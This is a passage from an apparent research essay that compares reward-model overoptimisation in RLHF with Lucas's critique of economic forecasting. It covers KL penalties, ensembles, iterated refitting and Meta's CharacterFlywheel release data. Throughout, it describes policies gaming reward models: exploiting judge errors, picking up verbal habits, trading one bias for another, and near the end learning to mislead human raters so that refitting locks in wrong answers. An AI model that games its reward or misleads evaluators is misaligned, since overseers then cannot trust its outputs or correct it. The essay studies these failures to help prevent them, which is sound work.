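Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims, and every claim in that 10% cites a long technical paper. A policy that learns to cite only such papers could get all its unsupported claims accepted, even though neither the criterion nor the judge has changed. Buyl and others, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that human raters had a lot of discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their judgements often varied.

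The weight of a criterion can also depend on the question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length is shorter for a summary than for creative writing. A rubric that gives conciseness the same weight for every request will fail when the mix of requests changes, but writing a separate rule for every case takes as many judgements as the comparisons the rubric replaced.

Developers can inspect written criteria and test each one separately. For example, they can replace the source of a well-supported claim with an irrelevant one and see whether the verdict changes. A single score also responds to such an edit, but it doesn't show which consideration was responsible. Testing criteria separately makes errors in a rubric easier to find, but it doesn't reveal missing criteria.

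### Changes that nobody named

Most of these methods protect a reward model only against changes that someone has listed or that already appear in the data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that they can miss important changes. In one of its examples, a reward model switched its preference from the right answer to the wrong one when the wrong answer was given a sentence calling it helpful and safe and the right answer was given a warning. The paper's remedy suppresses the internal features that such edits activate, but it finds those features using examples of the same kinds of edit.

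Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when developers stop a reward model from rewarding one feature, training may exploit a related one instead. Suppose, for example, that a reward model wrongly gives 1 point for each unit of length and 1 for each unit of confidence. Both features are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in the starting policy. With τ = 1, the best policy raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the score. The developers then remove the credit for length.

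| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting policy | Rise in confidence before the repair | Rise in confidence after it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If longer answers tend to be more hesitant, as in the top row, rewarding length had been holding confidence down, so the repair doubles the rise in confidence. The repaired reward model gives any text the same score in all three cases, so a fixed set of test answers can't distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that the same repair can succeed, overcorrect or replace one bias with another, depending on the starting policy, even though every test on a fixed set of answers gives identical results. This remains true even if the test includes the true reward.

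They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different length penalties. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The experiment shows that a repair can reach its stated target and still make the policy worse. It doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the errors, because the shorter answers may have reduced accuracy directly.

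Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Twelve reported a gain after optimisation but did not check enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure the true reward after optimisation.

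Defenders of these methods can reply, following Marschak's Maxim, that a reward model only has to hold for the policies developers train, not for every possible change. A KL penalty keeps those policies fairly close to the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment gives this reply some support, because training without the length penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence at their original levels. Yang and colleagues' policies kept improving throughout training, although their method is not guaranteed to separate quality from length. Rudebusch defended reduced-form relations in economics on similar grounds.

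The reply is strongest where developers can check the result, as Yang and colleagues could with mathematics. For open-ended conversation, they relied on the judgements of another AI model, and that model may share some of the reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against a repaired reward model and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They accept that this test can rule out new biases only among the features measured. The test also shows only how those policies turned out, whereas a structural relation would let developers predict the result for other policies before training them.

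## Small policy changes and repeated refitting as alternatives

Developers who can't build a reward model that stays accurate under every policy can instead keep the policy close to the one that supplied the comparisons, or collect new comparisons each time the policy changes. Economic forecasters do both with their fitted equations, and there is a good deal of theory about when each is safe.

### Changes too small to alter beliefs

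If a central bank raises interest rates slightly more than usual, people may attribute it to chance and behave as before. Equations fitted to past data will then still forecast correctly. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) call an intervention modest if it does not significantly shift people's beliefs about which regime, or rule, the bank is following.

In a model economy with two regimes, the money supply grows by about 3% a year under one and about 13% under the other. People can't observe the regime, so they infer it from money growth. A surprise increase in money therefore has a direct effect, which is the effect it would have if beliefs about the regime stayed the same, and a further effect if people revise those beliefs. Fitted equations capture only the direct effect, whereas Lucas's critique is about the effect of revised beliefs.

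The test for modesty is the ratio

(direct effect of the intervention) / (standard deviation of the direct effects of ordinary surprises)

An absolute value near 2 or above is a warning. The table gives results for output after four years, with both effects in standard deviations.

| Surprise money growth | Regimes | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ of a standard deviation a month for 48 months | 3% and 13% | 3.45 | −3.50 |
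| 8 standard deviations a month for 4 months | 3% and 13% | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| ⅓ of a standard deviation a month for 48 months | 3% and 13% | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| ⅔ of a standard deviation a month for 48 months | 6.4% and 9.4% | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The first two interventions add the same total amount of surprise. The short, intense one changes people's minds almost at once, but they change back when it stops. The long, mild one damages the forecast far more. If every monthly surprise had the same lasting effect, n surprises of size a in one direction would give a ratio of a√n, which is 4.6 for 48 surprises of ⅔. These surprises accumulate, whereas ordinary ones mostly cancel out. Training a policy also takes many small steps, which tend to push in the same direction.

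The last row is a false alarm, because the two regimes are so similar that people never change their minds. The ratio can also miss a real problem if people were already unsure which regime they were in.

Leeper and Zha applied the test to choices facing the Federal Reserve in September 1990. Holding the interest rate at 8.2% for four years would have required ever larger departures from the Fed's usual behaviour, and the ratio for output was −7.09. Modest interventions can still have large effects. Four months of tighter policy gave ratios no larger than 1.49, but it raised the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 to 53%, from 27% under the path the Fed actually followed.

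### What the KL penalty limits

The KL penalty resembles this test. People in Leeper and Zha's model compare how likely recent money growth would be under each regime. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two such likelihoods, so it measures how quickly someone who knew both policies could tell which one was writing the answers. If training shifts one normally distributed feature by z standard deviations, the divergence is z²/2, so a shift of 2 standard deviations gives a divergence of 2.

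A habit that users would notice can add just as little to the KL divergence. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to reply to counselling patients. With the reward model as its only reward, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. If the share started at 1%, this rise adds only about 2.1 to the divergence. Their training loss included a KL term, so a KL term does not always prevent such habits.

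The analogy fails because a reward model can be wrong whether or not anyone notices that the policy has changed, and because the penalty is the same for extra padding as for extra care. The penalty can also be high for a harmless change. If the starting policy uses British spelling in one answer in 1,000, switching every answer to it incurs a penalty of 6.9, although raters may not care at all. Leeper and Zha could treat a small departure as safe because their equations were correct as long as beliefs did not change, but developers have no similar assurance that a reward model's scores are correct.

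A limit used at Meta is in one respect closer to the economists' test, because it measures the size of the effect rather than the probability of the outputs. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their goal was engagement, which is different from the user's welfare. Before releasing a version, they checked how often a reward model rated its answers higher than the previous version's. The rate was typically between 50% and 65% for successful versions. For the twelfth, it was 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones, and engagement depth fell by 2.9% in a week-long trial.

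Meta has since aimed for about 60% and treated 65% as the maximum. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 65% corresponds to a score gap of 0.62 and 70.7% to a gap of 0.88. The threshold is therefore based on a fairly small difference in score gap and one bad release, though the next three versions restored the upward trend.

### Pessimism where reward models disagree

Developers can lower the reward wherever they have reason to doubt it, instead of limiting how far the policy moves. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined several reward models for this purpose. The simplest ensemble averages their scores, while a pessimistic one takes the lowest.

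Suppose three reward models score a careful answer 2, 2 and 2, and a padded one 5, 4 and −1. Averaging the scores favours the padded answer, 2.67 to 2, while pessimism, which uses the lowest score, favours the careful one, 2 to −1. Pessimism works here because the third model scored the padded answer low. If that score had been 4, both methods would have chosen the padded answer.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested ensembles that use the average of the reward models' scores and ensembles that use the minimum, over four rounds of training. Each round added a reward model fitted to answers from a different policy, which should make the models' errors less alike than if all the models had learned from the same answers. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging gave no significant gain over using the newest model alone. With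 160 million, both the average and the minimum improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the best method, fitting one reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. An ensemble also has to run all its models on every answer during training, so it doesn't clearly save computation.

### Refitting until the model stops changing

The second option is to refit. In the theory of performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, a function called the distribution map gives the data that would follow from releasing any particular model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the central theorem. Repeated refitting converges to a single model if

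ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the model's loss rises as its parameters move away from the best values, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the loss. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

For example, suppose an assistant flatters users more often when a model predicts that more of them like flattery, and some users come to like it as a result. If the model predicts a share p, let the actual share be 0.1 + 0.7p. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the slope, 0.7, is less than 1. A developer who starts with a prediction of 90% and refits after each release gets 73%, then 61%, then 53%, and eventually settles at 33%. If users reacted so strongly that the slope was above 1 or below −1, each refit would move the prediction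 further from the stable value.

The model that predicts 33% is stable, meaning that new data give no reason to change it. It isn't optimal, which in this theory means having the smallest error after release. For a single user who either likes flattery or doesn't, the expected squared error is

(p − m)² + m(1 − m)

where m is the actual share. At the stable point, this is 0.22. If the model predicts zero instead, only 10% of users like flattery and the error is 0.10. The prediction is slightly wrong, but users have become more alike and so easier to predict. The developer would never discover this by refitting, because the data collected at 33% keep confirming 33%. Here the most accurate model happens to discourage flattery, but with other numbers it could encourage it.

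Neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions on the loss, so developers can't rely on it directly, but it does suggest a reason to combine refitting with a KL penalty. Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often, and a refit changes the gap between their scores by 0.1. With τ = 1, the best policy's probability of giving each answer changes by about 2.5 percentage points. With τ = 0.1, it changes by about 23 points. A weak penalty therefore makes the next batch of data much more sensitive to small changes in the reward model, and that sensitivity is what stops refitting from converging.

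### What each round buys

Wolf and colleagues tested refitting under controlled conditions, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and this model labelled them. The researchers then fitted a new reward model to the labels and trained the policy against it.

In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended negative. The KL penalty did little to prevent this, since at the setting used, a divergence of 200 subtracted only 0.02 points of reward. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high divergence. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but some remained after the fourth under every method tested, and most methods gained little after the third.

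Pooling all the comparisons, about 4,000 by the end, gave the best results, partly because there was more data. But reward models fitted to only the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first round's, so comparisons from the current policy were more useful than the same number from the original one. Restarting training from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, one policy that had overoptimised in the second round never recovered.

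A fixed program rated the answers in this experiment, so refitting only had to account for new answers. Meta's records come from human annotators. The table shows how accurately reward models fitted to data up to a given date predicted annotators' choices in four batches from late 2024.

| Reward model fitted up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
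| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Within a month, the September reward model's accuracy on live chats fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, losing most of its advantage over guessing. Refitting restored the accuracy each time.

In the bottom row, the December model predicted September's choices as well as the September model did, so a single set of scores could fit both months. That should have been hard if annotators had come to judge the same texts differently. More likely, the conversations and answers changed, which Fybish and Susnjak call covariate shift, while the annotators' standards stayed much the same. But a reward model might also fit both months by recognising old and new answers by their style and applying different standards to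 each. Meta also kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant, so the result may not apply to ordinary users.

Checking whether a refit has worked can require more labels than the refit itself. Nie and colleagues found that single labels were good enough for training reward models but too noisy for testing them. When they tested against the label of one randomly chosen annotator, training raised accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% at best for models that score one answer at a time. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

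Baldo and colleagues had a less encouraging result with refitting. They listed the habits that their counselling policy had exploited, built about 15,000 new pairs of answers to correct them, and added these to the original 30,000 or so. Accuracy on the test set hardly moved, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model hacked it again, mostly through different habits. But no psychologist judged the new pairs. The preferred answer in each pair had none of the listed habits and was already in the top quarter of the old reward model's scores, so the refit could not correct mistakes missing from the list. The experiment shows that patching known faults isn't enough, but it didn't test whether fresh judgements would have helped.

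Their own method, Dynalize, makes corrections during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers and may add one habit to a list of penalties. A second model checks each answer against the list, and the reward becomes

reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of listed habits in the answer)

After 200 steps, the counselling policy scored 3.80 on an outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 for ordinary training on the reward model alone. The story-writing policy scored 60.5, compared with 54.8. Both final scores were higher than the best score ordinary training reached at any point. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which might have favoured the method, but a different judge found an even larger gap. Dynalize needs no new human labels, but it can only penalise a habit that has already appeared in several answers.

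### Learning from several past changes

There is a third approach in economics, which uses several past surprises to forecast the effect of a new rule without a full structural model. It comes from McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*

Suppose oil prices jump, the central bank raises interest rates by 1 point this year and 1 point next year, and inflation rises by 2 points. We want to know what would have happened if the bank had left rates alone. One past policy surprise raised rates by 1 point for a single year and lowered inflation by 0.3 points. Another, which people understood from the start, raised rates by 1 point in the first year and 2 in the second, and lowered inflation by 0.9 points. Half of each surprise, added together, raises rates by 1 point in both years and lowers inflation by 0.6 points. Inflation would therefore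 have risen by 2.6 points without the bank's response.

This answers Lucas's critique because people in the calculation expect the whole path of rates from the start, as they would under a new rule they understood. Matching the path with a new surprise every year would reproduce the rates but not the expectations people would have under that rule.

The method makes two main assumptions. The first is that the effects of surprises are proportional to their size and add together. The second is that people respond only to the path of interest rates they expect, whatever the reason for it. This fails if people treat the bank's decision as a sign of what it knows about the economy. McKay and Wolf add that the method is poorly suited to changes that move the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target.

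It also needs a lot of evidence. To match any possible path over 20 quarters, an economist needs 20 surprises with different time patterns. With fewer, McKay and Wolf choose the combination that comes closest. Using two well-known series of surprises, one short-lived and one gradual, they closely approximated most of the rules they tried, but not a fixed interest rate.

There seems to be no established counterpart for reward models, but we can sketch one. Developers would train several policies with different habits and have careful raters judge answers from all of them. Suppose one policy's answers are 1 unit longer than a baseline's and 0.1 worse, while another's have 1 more unit of length and 2 more of citations and are 0.5 better. If the effects add up, a planned policy that adds 2 units of each should be 0.4 better. The comparisons would also cover more kinds of answer than one policy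 supplies, which helps the reward model itself.

Both assumptions also apply to reward models. Raters would have to respond only to the answers, not to what they suggest about the assistant's motives, and the effects of separate changes would have to add up. In the training runs with edited reward models, forecasts of formatting and length were more accurate than forecasts of quality. Adding up effects may therefore work for short training runs and visible features but fail for quality, which developers care about most.

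Developers would also have to decide what to vary. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, point out that learning how people respond to each of a model's many parameters would take a very large number of releases. They suggest modelling the response to the few things that people can see and act on. A college applicant can retake a language test but can't change her age, so her behaviour depends on how the college treats different test scores. For an assistant, developers would vary features such as length, confidence and citations. They would still miss the effect of a habit that nobody thought to vary, such as using the word "galactic", which ended up in almost every story that Baldo and colleagues' policy wrote.

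### When these approaches fail

Staying close to the starting policy also limits how much it can improve. Under the bound from Aouad and colleagues, a policy limited to a KL divergence of 2 can gain at most 2 standard deviations of true reward, and a gain of 10 requires a divergence of at least 50. Meta avoided this limit by refitting the reward model between small steps. If each of eight versions beat the previous one at the ceiling rate of 65% and the score gaps added up, the final version would beat the original 99% of the time. The small steps add up to a large change, which only the new comparisons made along the way justify.

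Developers cannot keep policy changes small when they move to a much stronger base model, because nearly all the answers change at once. The old comparisons may contain nothing like the new answers. The third approach has the same problem, because no combination of weak policies behaves like a strong one. Developers then need new comparisons before they train, and the raters must be able to judge the new answers.

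If raters can't judge the new answers accurately, refitting may make things worse. In the experiment on misled raters, people judging answers about long passages were wrong 58.5% of the time after the policy was trained. A reward model refitted to those judgements would learn to prefer many of the wrong answers. Repeated refitting could even converge on a policy whose answers mislead raters so consistently that each new batch of comparisons agrees with the reward model. This policy would be a stable point in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense.

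Refitting also corrects problems only after they occur. The convergence theorem describes where the process ends up, but gives no bound on the harm done by the models released along the way. Meta typically tried each new version on about 10% of users for a week, which was long enough to catch the twelfth version's fall in engagement but would probably be too short to detect a growing dependence on the characters or a gradual change in what users want. Paid raters can catch some faults before release, but they can't show how users will change over months of use, so the data needed to refit for slow harms exist only once the harm has begun.
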